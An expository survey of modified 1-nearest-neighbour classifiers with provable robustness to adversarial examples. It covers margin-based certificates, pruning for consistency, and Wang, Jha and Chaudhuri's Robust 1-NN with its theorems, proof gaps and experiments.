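# Modified 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers with provable robustness to adversarial examples

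## The nearest-neighbour rule, its margin, and pruning before adversarial examples (1967 to 2015)

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) stores a set of labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Fix and Hodges introduced nearest-neighbour classification in 1951, and people still use it, partly because it needs only a way to measure distance. Since 2017 several groups have modified the rule so that small, deliberate changes to an input provably cannot change its label. Some prune the stored examples or require the nearest example to be clearly closer than any example with a different label. Others learn the distance measure or the stored points themselves.

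"Provably" has different meanings in this literature. A theorem may describe the limit of infinite training data, while a certificate covers one input and one trained classifier. Experiments usually measure how often known attacks fail, which does not prove robustness. A classifier can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### Cells, attacks and budgets

Each training example has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs closer to that example than to any other. 1-NN gives every input in a cell the label of its example, so the decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. Under Euclidean distance, the wall between two cells is part of the perpendicular bisector of their examples. If a training example is mislabelled, 1-NN gives its entire cell the wrong label. The k-NN rule instead takes a vote among the k closest examples, so for k > 1 a single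 example no longer decides the label of its whole cell.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier change its label. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues trace the systematic study of such inputs to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible strip) and neural networks, and they wrote the attack as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

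Defining "slightly" requires a norm and a number. The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in the chosen norm. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) cites 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as standard budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. A change within the L-infinity budget can far exceed the L2 budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if every one changes by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

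Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, supplied the definitions that later work on nearest neighbours uses. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Only a constant classifier has a large radius everywhere, since any other has inputs right next to its decision boundary, so they average over the data. Astuteness at radius r is the probability that the classifier labels a random example correctly and has a robustness radius of at least r there. Robust accuracy estimates astuteness as the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within distance r.

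The robustness radius is hard to measure. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.7 proves that the radius is at most 0.7, but a failed attack proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. Brau and colleagues describe how defences withstood known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A certificate is a proof that the radius is at least some value, called the certified radius. True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified figure and at most the figure measured by attacks.

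Brau and colleagues caution that a certificate establishes only that the label is stable. If the classifier is wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Robust accuracy therefore counts only the inputs that are both stable and correct.

### Half the margin is a certified radius

Complete verification of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient for large networks in general. For 1-NN, two distances and a subtraction are enough for a valid certificate.

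Take an input x. Let s be its distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and t its distance to the nearest training example of any other class. The margin at x is t − s. Now an adversary moves x by a distance e. By the triangle inequality, the same-class example that was s away is at most s + e away after the move. By the same inequality, every example of another class is still at least t − e away. The label cannot change while

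s + e < t − e, which is to say while e < (t − s)/2.

Half the margin is therefore a certified radius. For example, if the nearest same-class example is at distance 1 and the nearest other-class example is at distance 3, the certified radius is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. After a move of 0.9, the distances are at worst 1.9 and 2.1, so the label stays the same. Both distances can equal 2 after a move of 1, so this argument no longer guarantees the label.

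The true radius can be larger than half the margin, depending on where the examples lie. If x is at 0 on a line, with its same-class neighbour at −1 and the rival at 3, the boundary is at their midpoint, 1, and the certificate is exact. If the same-class neighbour is at +1 instead, the distances from x and the certificate stay the same, but the boundary moves to 2. Half the margin is therefore a lower bound on the true radius, and later methods recover some or all of the difference.

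Hagai and Weiss give the same theorem in L2, showing that 1-NN has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2 on test inputs with margin greater than δ, provided that the nearest example has the right label. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as long as the budget uses the same distance. An L2 certificate needs a much larger radius to cover an L-infinity budget. For the L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the L2 radius must be about 1.74, which requires a margin of about 3.5.

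For a training example, s is 0 because the example is its own nearest neighbour. If differently labelled examples all lie at least D apart, 1-NN is therefore robust at every training example to any L2 change smaller than D/2. Hagai and Weiss point out that many modern classifiers lack this robustness, since tiny changes can flip their output even on the images they trained on.

### What noisy labels cost

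For its first half century, nearest-neighbour theory was concerned with accuracy. *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier* (Kontorovich and Weiss, 2014) summarises the founding result, which Cover and Hart published in 1967. As the training set grows, the error rate of 1-NN almost surely approaches a value between R and 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible on the data distribution.

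Even with unlimited data, 1-NN can err more often than the Bayes-optimal classifier because it copies one neighbour's random label. Suppose there are two classes, and an input at x belongs to class 1 with probability η. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is so close to x that the two labels are effectively independent draws with the same probabilities. 1-NN errs when they differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the likelier class, so it errs with probability equal to the smaller of η and 1 − η. If η is 0.9 everywhere, the Bayes-optimal error is 10% and the 1-NN error is 18%.

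Both ends of Cover and Hart's range follow from this. Uniform noise, as in the 0.9 example, gives the upper end. A distribution gives the lower end if every label is either certain, so that neither classifier errs, or a fair coin flip, so that both err half the time. In between, 1-NN errs more often than the optimal classifier because it copies a single neighbour's label, which may be the less likely one. A tenth of its cells in the example are islands of the minority label, and more data make these islands smaller and more numerous but do not remove them.

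Voting among the k nearest neighbours removes them. If k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of training examples, the error of k-NN converges to R, a property called Bayes consistency. Kontorovich and Weiss still saw two practical problems with k-NN. A naive implementation stores the whole sample and searches it for every query. The known error bounds also contain R, which nobody knows in advance, so a user cannot compute them for a given training set or use them to choose k.

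### Smaller training sets

An older line of work deleted training examples mainly to save memory and time. In 1968 Hart posed the problem of finding the smallest subset of the training set such that 1-NN on the subset gives every training example its own label. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch (2014) call this the nearest neighbour condensing problem in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*. The problem is NP-hard. Hart proposed a greedy rule that repeatedly adds examples the current subset misclassifies. It takes on the order of n³ steps for n training examples, which later work cut to n². Neither version guarantees how close its subset is in size to the smallest one. Gates (1972), Ritter and colleagues (1975) and Wilson and Martinez (2000) proposed further heuristics.

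Condensing of this kind does not remove noise, because a subset that reproduces every training label also reproduces the wrong ones. If an example in the middle of a dense cluster is mislabelled, its nearest neighbour in the subset must have the same wrong label, so the region around the example is still misclassified.

The condensing problem also makes sense only for k = 1, which is one reason this literature stays with a single neighbour. Gottlieb and colleagues give a counterexample for k = 3, with two positive examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and two negative ones at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each example's three nearest neighbours are itself and the two of the opposite class, so the majority vote mislabels it, and even the full training set cannot reproduce its own labels.

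### 1-NN as a large-margin classifier

The link between 1-NN and margins came from von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004). In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, they looked for a counterpart to the support vector machine for data that have distances but no coordinates, such as strings compared by edit distance. They used the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the distance its input moved. A function with a small constant cannot change quickly from one class to the other.

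They look for a function f that is at least +1 on every positive training example and at most −1 on every negative one, with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. Let γ be the smallest distance between two differently labelled training examples. (The papers of this period call γ the margin. Here it is the separation of the training set, since the margin belongs to a single input.) Across the closest such pair, f has to climb by at least 2 over a distance of γ, so its constant is at least 2/γ. This function attains the minimum:

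g(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative − distance from x to the nearest positive) / γ

It is positive exactly when the nearest training example is positive. 1-NN is therefore a solution to the large-margin problem, a result that von Luxburg and Bousquet called surprising.

Since g changes by at most 2/γ per unit of distance, its sign cannot flip within a distance of |g(x)| divided by 2/γ, which equals half the margin at x. This distance is a certificate for x. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial on certified neural networks around the same calculation, dividing the lead of the winning score by a known Lipschitz constant. Von Luxburg and Bousquet applied the idea only to the training examples, showing that each lies at least γ/2 from the decision boundary. They then used the Lipschitz constant to measure the classifier's complexity and bound its error on new data.

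The error bound was weak in two ways. For data in a d-dimensional cube with d of 3 or more, the complexity term shrinks only like n^(−1/d). And γ depends on the worst pair in the training set, so one mislabelled example next to a correct one drives the constant up for the whole classifier. They offered a soft version that tolerates some violations and can be solved as a linear program, but warned that it might overfit if one searches over all Lipschitz functions.

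### Compression as a reason to trust a margin

The obvious repair is to delete the offending examples. In 2010 Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer showed how to do this efficiently, with error bounds that shrink like n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, when there is a margin. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch then found a much simpler argument for why a large separation should mean low error, based on the fact that a well-separated training set can be compressed.

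Gottlieb and colleagues prune a training set in which distances are scaled so that the two furthest examples are 1 apart, and differently labelled examples are at least γ apart. Their algorithm goes through the examples in any order and keeps one only if it lies at least γ from everything kept so far. Every discarded example is therefore closer than γ to a kept one, so its nearest kept neighbour must share its label, and the kept examples reproduce every label in the training set. Because the kept examples are at least γ apart, there are at most (1/γ)^(D+1) of them, with 1/γ rounded up. Here D is the doubling dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-sized balls needed to cover any ball, which behaves like ordinary dimension but doesn't require coordinates. Gottlieb and colleagues also proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can in general come much closer to the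 size of the smallest subset that reproduces every label.

Real training sets are rarely separated at a useful γ, so one first deletes some number m of examples to make them so. Let ℓ be the limit on the number kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most

m/(n − ℓ) + √( ((ℓ + 2) log n + log(1/δ)) / (2(n − ℓ)) ).

The first term grows with the share of examples deleted, and the second with how fine-grained the classifier is. A larger γ raises the first and lowers the second. With a million examples, a doubling dimension of 2, a separation of 0.1 after deleting 1% of the data, and δ of 0.05, ℓ is 1,000 and the bound is about 9%. If the doubling dimension is 10 instead, ℓ is a hundred billion, far more than the number of examples, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. This is a serious limitation for photographs unless their intrinsic dimension turns out to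 be very low.

Gottlieb and colleagues made seven two-class tasks from survey data on forest cover, each with 2,000 training examples, and averaged the results over 164 trials. On one task, with straight-line distance, Hart's rule kept about 855 examples and scored 73.8%, against 76.2% for plain 1-NN on the full set. The new method kept about 1,983 examples with essentially no loss of accuracy. A further heuristic reduced that to roughly 1,750 and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They reported that compression did not improve accuracy, although the theory had suggested it might, and left the question for later work.

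### Deleting examples until 1-NN is consistent

Cover and Hart had shown that the error of 1-NN can stay above the Bayes error even with unlimited training data. Kontorovich and Weiss proved that deleting training points with essentially the 2010 algorithm makes the error converge to the Bayes error. By their account, this was the first consistency result for an efficiently trainable 1-NN classifier.

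For a given γ, a positive and a negative example conflict if they lie closer than γ. These conflicts are the edges of a bipartite graph, with the positive examples on one side and the negative examples on the other. Removing every conflict requires deleting at least one end of each edge, and the smallest set of examples that does this is a minimum vertex cover. Finding one is intractable in general, but in a bipartite graph König's theorem makes the problem equivalent to finding a maximum matching, which takes about n^2.376 steps.

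Suppose the positive examples lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the negative ones at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mislabelled negative at 0.15. When γ is 0.3, the mislabelled example conflicts with all four positives, and there are no other conflicts. Deleting it removes every conflict, whereas keeping it would require deleting all four positives. The deletion increases the separation from 0.05 to 0.5. Raising γ to 0.55 would require deleting a second example, either the positive at 0.3 or the negative at 0.8, and would increase the separation only to 0.6.

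The same arithmetic explains why pruning restores accuracy in noisy regions. In a patch narrower than γ where 90% of the examples are positive, every negative conflicts with every positive, so deleting all the negatives normally removes every conflict with the fewest deletions. 1-NN on the pruned set then predicts positive throughout the patch, in effect taking a majority vote, and its error there falls from 18% to the optimal 10%. The vote happens once, during training, and each prediction still uses a single neighbour.

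The choice of γ remains. Too small, and the islands survive. Too large, and the deletions eat into regions where the classes really do meet. Kontorovich and Weiss try every distance between a positive and a negative example as a candidate and pick the one with the lowest total of training error and penalty, a strategy known as structural risk minimisation. The training error here counts the examples that the pruned classifier fails to handle with a full margin, which are at most the ones deleted. The leading part of the penalty is

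(4/γ) × (c/n)^(1/(2(D+1))),

where c is a constant that depends only on the doubling dimension D. A second part shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2). For large n, the chance that the true error exceeds this penalised training error by more than some ε falls exponentially in nε². (The ε here is only a tolerance on the error rate and has nothing to do with an adversary's budget.)

The consistency proof combines two results. First, by the bound just given, the classifier's error on new data cannot be much higher than its penalised training error. Second, Kontorovich and Weiss show that some Lipschitz function with a small enough γ comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error, even when near misses count as mistakes. With that γ fixed, the penalty goes to zero as the data grow. The algorithm picks the best available γ, so its penalised error is no higher than the penalised error at this fixed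 γ. The error of the pruned 1-NN therefore converges to R with probability one.

Unlike the bounds for k-NN, the penalty depends on no unknown property of the distribution except its dimension, so it can be computed. Halving its leading term takes 64 times as much data at a doubling dimension of 2, and about four million times as much at 10. The theorem is about the limit, and the penalty is of little use as a numerical guarantee for image-sized problems. The full search over γ also takes about n^4.376 steps, and Kontorovich and Weiss replaced the exact vertex cover with a greedy approximation in their own experiments.

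Those experiments used artificial data, points along a spiral in the plane whose label probability rises and falls as the spiral turns. Their formulas imply that the best possible error is about 18% and that plain 1-NN must level off at 25%. Averaged over 100 runs, plain 1-NN did not approach the optimum. Pruned 1-NN with γ chosen by cross-validation (testing candidates on held-out data) had the lowest error throughout. The version with the theoretical penalty had higher error on small samples but caught up on large ones, and it ran faster than the methods that needed cross-validation, including k-NN and a support vector machine. The experiments demonstrate the benefit of pruning clearly, but only on one two-dimensional problem built to have noisy labels.

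*Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) describes an alternative to enforcing a separation, which keeps a spread-out subset of points and gives each Voronoi cell the majority label of the training examples inside it. *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression* (2017) proves that a compression-based 1-NN is also Bayes-consistent in finite-dimensional metric spaces. It uses a new argument because the margin-based proof did not apply.

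### Stability around a test input

Wang and colleagues' 2018 review of nearest-neighbour theory noted that all of it dealt with accuracy rather than robustness. In hindsight the two seem closely related, because Kontorovich and Weiss were already deleting the examples that leave 1-NN with tiny robustness radii. In the example on the line, deleting the stray negative raises the certified radius of a test input at 0.25 from 0.025 to 0.25.

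But nobody was computing that number, and the procedure does not optimize for it. Its γ controls statistical complexity, and the algorithm chooses the value that minimizes the error bound, without considering a perturbation budget. The error bound also averages over inputs drawn from the data distribution, but an adversary need not draw inputs from it.

A wide separation between training examples also does not guarantee a large certified radius for test inputs. After pruning, the classes on the same line are 0.5 apart, and every remaining training example is at least 0.25 from the boundary. A test input at 0.54 is 0.24 from the nearest positive and 0.26 from the nearest negative, so its certified radius is only 0.01.

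## The first robust 1-nearest-neighbour algorithm (2017 to 2018)

Wang and colleagues made 1-NN robust by deleting training examples, as Kontorovich and Weiss had done to make it accurate. They posted their paper in June 2017 and published the final version in 2018. It covers two-class problems with Euclidean distance. The adversary knows the training set, the type of classifier and all its settings, but can change only the test input.

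Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a classifier may have small robustness radii. The data distribution may keep robustness low however much training data there is, the training set may be too small, or the learning algorithm may use the data badly, in which case a variant could do better. They compare the first two to bias and variance in ordinary statistics. To measure the first, they define distributional robustness at radius r as the share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r in the limit of infinite training data.

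### More data can shrink the radius

As before, η(x) is the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1, called positive from here on. Theorem 3.1, the paper's main negative result, assumes that inputs near x follow a probability density, that the label at x is uncertain (η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1), and that η is continuous around x. Under these conditions, for every fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN at x converges in probability to 0 as the training set grows. This means that the probability of the radius exceeding any given positive distance approaches 0.

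Wang and colleagues sketched a short proof for k = 1 in slides for a talk that Chaudhuri gave in December 2017. Both labels occur in any ball around x, however small, so with enough data the ball contains two training examples with different labels. 1-NN gives each of these examples its training label, so at least one of them gets a different label from x. That example is an adversarial input inside the ball.

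This argument fails with voting, because the neighbours of a training example can outvote its own label. The proof for larger k therefore uses many small, non-overlapping balls close to x. With enough data, each ball contains the k nearest neighbours of its own centre. The balls share no examples, so each one gives a separate chance that the k labels nearest its centre have the wrong majority. That chance is small but does not shrink as the data grow, and the proof can use any number of balls.

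Suppose 90% of the examples around x are positive. With k = 3, the vote at any one centre goes negative with probability 2.8%, so with 200 balls the chance of no negative vote is about 0.3%. With k = 11, that probability falls to about 1 in 3,400, and it takes about 20,000 balls to make the chance of no negative vote equally small. A larger fixed k therefore increases the number of balls needed for the failure to occur, but does not prevent it.

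In the same 90% region, 1-NN's accuracy stays at 82% however much data it has, but its astuteness at any positive radius goes to zero because the nearest minority example gets ever closer. If the inputs are spread evenly over a plane with n examples per unit area, and a tenth of them have the minority label, the average distance to the nearest minority example is about 0.05 for n = 1,000 and 0.005 for n = 100,000.

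How quickly this happens depends heavily on dimension. Halving the distance takes four times as much data in the plane, about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions, and 2^784 times as much in the 784 dimensions of a small greyscale image. Wang and colleagues note that the theorem also holds, with a longer proof, for data on a lower-dimensional surface, where the surface's dimension determines the rate. The theorem describes a limit that an image dataset may be far from reaching. The adversarial examples that people find for 1-NN on a few thousand images need a different explanation, such as too little data.

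The theorem is silent about regions where the label is certain, and there 1-NN does well. In the talk's version of the positive result, the expected share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r is no lower than

P(the input lies at least 2r + t inside a region with only one label) − P(no training example lies within t of the input).

The two distances match the half-margin certificate. If r is 0.1 and t is 0.05, an input that passes both tests has a correctly labelled example within 0.05 and no example of the other class within 0.25. Half the difference between these distances is 0.1, which equals r. For any fixed t, the second probability goes to zero as the data grow, so only the depth of the region still matters. Between the certain and uncertain regions, the outcome depends on the distribution.

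### Voting with a very large k

Wang and colleagues next let k grow with the training set. They prove that if k is of order √(dn log n), where d is the dimension of the data and n is the number of training examples, k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier in the limit of large n.

The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the more likely label, so its robustness radius at x is at least r if η stays on one side of 1/2 throughout the ball of radius r around x. Its astuteness is the probability that a random example falls at such a point and has the more likely label. Deep inside the 90% region, it is correct and robust on 90% of examples, and k-NN approaches this with a large enough k. k-NN is also fragile wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is. Later researchers questioned whether to aim for the Bayes-optimal classifier, since the most accurate classifier is not necessarily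 the most astute.

An adversary can choose any input near x, so the vote has to be correct at all of them. This is much harder than being correct at one typical input, and it is why k has to be so large. In a random sample of n examples, the fraction that are positive and fall in a given ball can differ from its true probability by about √(d log n / n) when the bound has to hold for every ball simultaneously. A ball with k examples contains a fraction k/n of the sample. Dividing the deviation by this fraction gives a possible error of about √(dn log n)/k in the ball's average label. This error is small everywhere only if k is a large multiple of √(dn log n).

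The theorem also requires the input x to lie some way inside the region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. The neighbours of an attacked input x′ come from a ball around x′ that contains roughly a share k/n of the data. For every x′ within r of x, η must stay some minimum distance from 1/2 throughout that ball. As n grows, both the share and this distance can go to zero. Under mild continuity conditions, the region covered by the theorem then expands to fill the region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust.

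Wang and colleagues consider this k too high for practical use. For 2,000 points in the plane, √(dn log n) is about 174, which is feasible. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels, it is about 3,450, which is more than the number of images. For two million such images, it is about 150,000. These figures leave out an unspecified constant factor. Bayes consistency, which concerns only accuracy, allows k to grow much more slowly. Wang and colleagues leave open whether robustness requires the faster growth.

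### Choosing which examples to keep

1-NN is robust around a point x when a correctly labelled example is close to x and every example of the other class is far away. More data help with the first condition but not the second, because real training sets contain differently labelled examples that lie close together. The remedy is to delete some of these examples, but it is hard to decide which ones.

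The version that Chaudhuri presented in December 2017 chose among all the subsets of the training data in which examples with opposite labels are far enough apart. Wang and colleagues wanted the subset whose surroundings contain the most probability, so that as many future inputs as possible have a stored example nearby. They planned to estimate that probability from extra unlabelled data, but such data are usually unavailable, the best subset is hard to find, and the size of the surroundings needs tuning. In their experiments at that stage, they instead kept the largest subset with the required separation. With two classes, finding this subset reduces to the matching problem that Kontorovich and Weiss had already used.

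In the final paper, Wang and colleagues reject that shortcut because the largest separated subset is unstable even when n is large. For example, suppose that examples lie on a line, with all those below 0 positive and all those above 0 negative, equally dense on both sides, and that the required gap is 1. Any gap of length 1 that includes 0 requires about the same number of deletions. Which gap requires the fewest depends on random clumps in the sample, so the resulting boundary can fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A new sample of the same size would put the boundary somewhere else, and a larger sample would not make its position stable. It is difficult to prove anything about individual inputs if the boundary can shift like this everywhere.

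The final algorithm, Robust 1-NN, removes some of this freedom by first identifying examples whose labels the surrounding data strongly support and keeping all of them. It has three settings: a defence radius r, a permitted failure probability δ, and a number Δ between 0 and 1/2 that sets how far a vote must be from a tie.

1. For each training example, find its k_n nearest neighbours in the training set, where k_n = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the positive share among them is above 1/2 + Δ, the example's confident label is positive. If the share is below 1/2 − Δ, the confident label is negative. Otherwise the example has no confident label.
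2. Mark an example as protected if its confident label matches its actual label and every training example within r of it has the same confident label. (Wang and colleagues call these examples red.)
3. Find the largest subset of the training set that contains every protected example and in which differently labelled examples are more than r apart.
4. Discard the rest and run ordinary 1-NN on that subset.

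Two protected examples can never conflict. If a protected positive and a protected negative lay within r of each other, step 2 would require them to have the same confident label, yet each has a confident label equal to its own. Step 3 therefore always has a solution. One can find it by deleting every example that conflicts with a protected one, and then solving the usual matching problem for the examples that remain. (Wang and colleagues call the resulting set r-separated. Later papers use that term for a gap of 2r.)

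An example with a stray label does not stop its neighbours from being protected. Suppose 99% of the examples in a region are positive. A negative example there has mostly positive neighbours, so its confident label is positive. This disagrees with its own label, so it is not protected. A positive example beside it is protected because it and everything around it, including the negative example, have a positive confident label. The algorithm therefore removes the negative example. Without step 1, it could detect only that the two examples conflict, not which one to remove.

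The vote in step 1 can be much smaller than the vote in k-NN because it only has to be right at the n training examples, and an adversary cannot move those. For a single example, the chance of a misleading vote falls exponentially in k_n, so a logarithmic number of neighbours is enough to make all n votes reliable together. In their experiment on digit images, Wang and colleagues used n = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.45. Then log(2n/δ) = log 40,000 ≈ 10.6, and

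k_n = 3 × 10.6 / 0.2025 ≈ 157.

With a thousand times as many images, k_n would rise only to about 259. The algorithm uses these neighbours only during training, and each later prediction uses a single stored example.

With a Δ of 0.45, an example passes the test only if more than 95% of its neighbours, meaning at least 150 of 157, have the same label. In a region where 90% of the labels are positive, only 141 neighbours are positive on average, so most examples there fail. One example without a confident label also removes protection from everything within r of it. Step 3 may still keep examples that lose protection. But where no example is protected, Robust 1-NN is identical to the shortcut that Wang and colleagues had rejected, which keeps the largest separated subset. With these settings, the algorithm therefore differs from the shortcut only where the labels are very clean over a neighbourhood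 of 157 examples.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, Robust 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at every input in a certain region. Here τ is a small distance used only in the analysis.

An input x belongs to the region if it meets two conditions. The first is that the same label must be clearly more likely throughout a ball around x with a radius of about r + τ, and slightly beyond it, so that η is either above 1/2 + Δ everywhere in the ball or below 1/2 − Δ everywhere. The radius includes τ because the proof relies on a protected example that may lie up to τ away from x, and the same label must be clearly more likely everywhere within r of that example. The condition extends slightly beyond the ball to cover the neighbours whose labels are used in the vote on examples near its edge.

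The second condition, on density, is that the ball of radius τ around x has probability at least of order (d log n)/n. The ball then almost certainly contains a training example with the more likely label, and the algorithm will protect that example. For any fixed τ, this requirement weakens as n grows, so with unlimited data it holds for most inputs even when τ is very small.

Robust 1-NN improves on plain 1-NN in the first condition, because it tolerates noise as long as one label is in the majority, while plain 1-NN needs regions where η is exactly 0 or 1. In an example from the December 2017 slides, a region has 70% positive and 30% negative labels, and distributional robustness there is 0 for plain 1-NN and 1 for the modified algorithm. In the final version, Δ must be below 0.2 for a 70% share to count as confident. As in Kontorovich and Weiss's work, the deletions have nearly the same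 effect as a vote among many neighbours, but here the proof covers every input that an adversary could reach from x.

The density condition is very hard to satisfy for images. With 784 pixels and 2,000 images, (d log n)/n is about 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. With all 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the figure is 0.14. A ball of radius τ would then have to contain roughly a seventh of the data, even before any constant factor is applied, which rules out a small τ. Real images may have a much lower effective dimension, but the theorem uses the number of pixels. It therefore gives no numerical guarantee for image datasets of ordinary size, only a reason to expect that pruning helps.

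### A factor of two

The radius in the theorem also appears to be about twice what the algorithm can deliver.

The density condition guarantees a protected example z with the right label within τ of x. After step 3, every stored example of the other class is more than r from z, and therefore more than r − τ from x. The margin at x is then more than (r − τ) − τ = r − 2τ. Half the margin is a certified radius, so the certified radius at x is at least r/2 − τ.

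The theorem's figure thus equals the margin, not half of it. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues derive r − 2τ by showing that every stored example of the other class is at least that far from any input within τ of x. But the decision boundary runs roughly halfway between those examples and the ones around x, so an adversary can reach it with a much smaller perturbation. The argument also does not cover inputs further than τ from x, which are the ones that matter for a radius of r − 2τ.

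The algorithm falls short of this figure on some distributions, so a better proof could not establish it. One example is the same line, with only positive examples below 0 and only negative examples above it, but with the negatives twice as dense. Here r is 1 and τ is 0.05. With plenty of data, the protected examples are the positives below about −1 and the negatives above about 1. The algorithm has to open a gap of length 1 somewhere between them, and it deletes the fewest examples by removing the sparser positives between −1 and 0. The stored positives then end near −1, the stored negatives start near 0, and the boundary falls near −0.5.

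An input at −1.1 lies 1.1 inside the positive region, so it meets the label condition, and it has plenty of training examples around it. Its distance to the boundary is 0.6, which is less than the theorem's bound of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The half-margin bound of 0.45 holds.

In the slides from the 2017 talk, Wang and colleagues correctly state that 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at x if a correctly labelled training example lies at distance s from x and every example of the other class is more than 2r + 2s from that training example. Their guarantee for the earlier version of the algorithm is likewise for sets separated by 2r plus a small amount. They seem to have lost the factor of two when they revised the algorithm.

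Running Robust 1-NN with a defence radius of 2r fixes this, since the same argument then gives a radius of r − τ, or about r. The guarantee covers a smaller region, because one label must now lead throughout a ball of radius 2r + τ, and the algorithm has to delete more examples. The qualitative claim still holds, since with unlimited data Robust 1-NN has a positive radius in noisy regions where plain 1-NN has none.

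### The experiments

The theorem gives no useful numbers for datasets of realistic size, so the practical case for the algorithm depends on how well it performs under attack. Wang and colleagues chose three two-class datasets with different ratios of examples to dimensions.

- Halfmoon is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, with random noise added to the points.
- MNIST 1v7 consists of handwritten ones and sevens as images of 784 pixels, with 1,000 training images of each digit.
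- Abalone is a table of physical measurements of shellfish, and the task is to tell older animals from younger ones. (One copy of the paper puts the dividing line at 12.5 years, another at 10.5.)

They fixed Δ at 0.45 and δ at 0.1, and chose the defence radius r on a separate validation set the same size as the test set.

Wang and colleagues compared Robust 1-NN with plain 1-NN and with two versions of adversarial training adapted to nearest neighbours. For a neural network, adversarial training means generating attacks during training and teaching the network to resist them. 1-NN has no weights to adjust, so they attacked each training example and added the altered copy to the training set with the original's label. One version used copies from the attack being tested, and the other used copies from all the attacks in the experiment.

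This kind of augmentation can do harm. Suppose the training set consists of a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 1, with the boundary at 0.5. If the attack moves each example 0.3 towards the other, the copies land at 0.3 and 0.7, and the boundary stays at 0.5. If it moves them by 0.6, the positive copy lands at 0.6 and the negative copy at 0.4. The negative copy is now only 0.4 away from the original positive example, whose robustness radius drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Tuning on validation data should rule out the worst distances, but storing more examples does not remove conflicts between labels. A stray example in the middle of the other class also gets a copy, so its label covers a larger region.

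The attacks came in two groups. In the white-box attacks, the adversary knows the training set. The direct attack finds the nearest training example with a different label and moves the input straight toward it by the full attack radius. The other white-box attack addresses the fact that the output of 1-NN is constant within each cell, so small changes to the input don't show which way to move it. It uses a kernel classifier as a stand-in, which gives every training label a weight that falls with distance. The kernel classifier's output changes smoothly, so the attacker can find the direction that lowers the score fastest.

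In the black-box attacks, the adversary can only query the target classifier. The adversary uses the answers to train a substitute, either a kernel classifier or a neural network, then finds an adversarial example for the substitute and tries it on the target. Earlier work had found that examples built against other types of classifier rarely fool nearest neighbours, and the experiments had the same result.

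Wang and colleagues found that Robust 1-NN performed about as well as or better than plain 1-NN and the augmented versions across the three datasets. On MNIST, they measured slightly lower accuracy for Robust 1-NN than for its competitors at small attack radii, but higher accuracy at large radii.

Pruning would be expected to produce this pattern. To open a gap between the classes, the algorithm deletes correctly labelled examples near the border, and some test images whose nearest neighbours were deleted now get the wrong label even without an attack. Many of the remaining images end up further from the boundary, which helps only against attacks large enough to have crossed the old one. Whether pruning is worthwhile therefore depends on the perturbation budget, and for small budgets on MNIST, a simpler method would have done slightly better. A later group tested Robust 1-NN again when it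 introduced adversarial pruning.

### What the attacks could measure

The direct attack has an odd feature in print. Let x′ be the nearest training example with a different label. Wang and colleagues give the attacked input as

x + r (x − x′)/‖x − x′‖,

in the slides as well as in the paper. The vector x − x′ points from x′ towards x, so adding a multiple of it to x moves the input away from the rival example. Put x at 0 on a line, with its same-class neighbour at −1 and the rival at 3, and let the attack radius be 1.5. The printed formula sends the input to −1.5, which is 0.5 from its own class and 4.5 from the rival, and the attack fails. With x′ − x in place of x − x′, the input goes to 1.5, which is 2.5 from its own class and 1.5 from the rival, and the label flips. The reversed sign is most likely a misprint, since a step in the printed direction usually takes the input further into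 its own class. Anyone who implements the attack from the formula should correct it.

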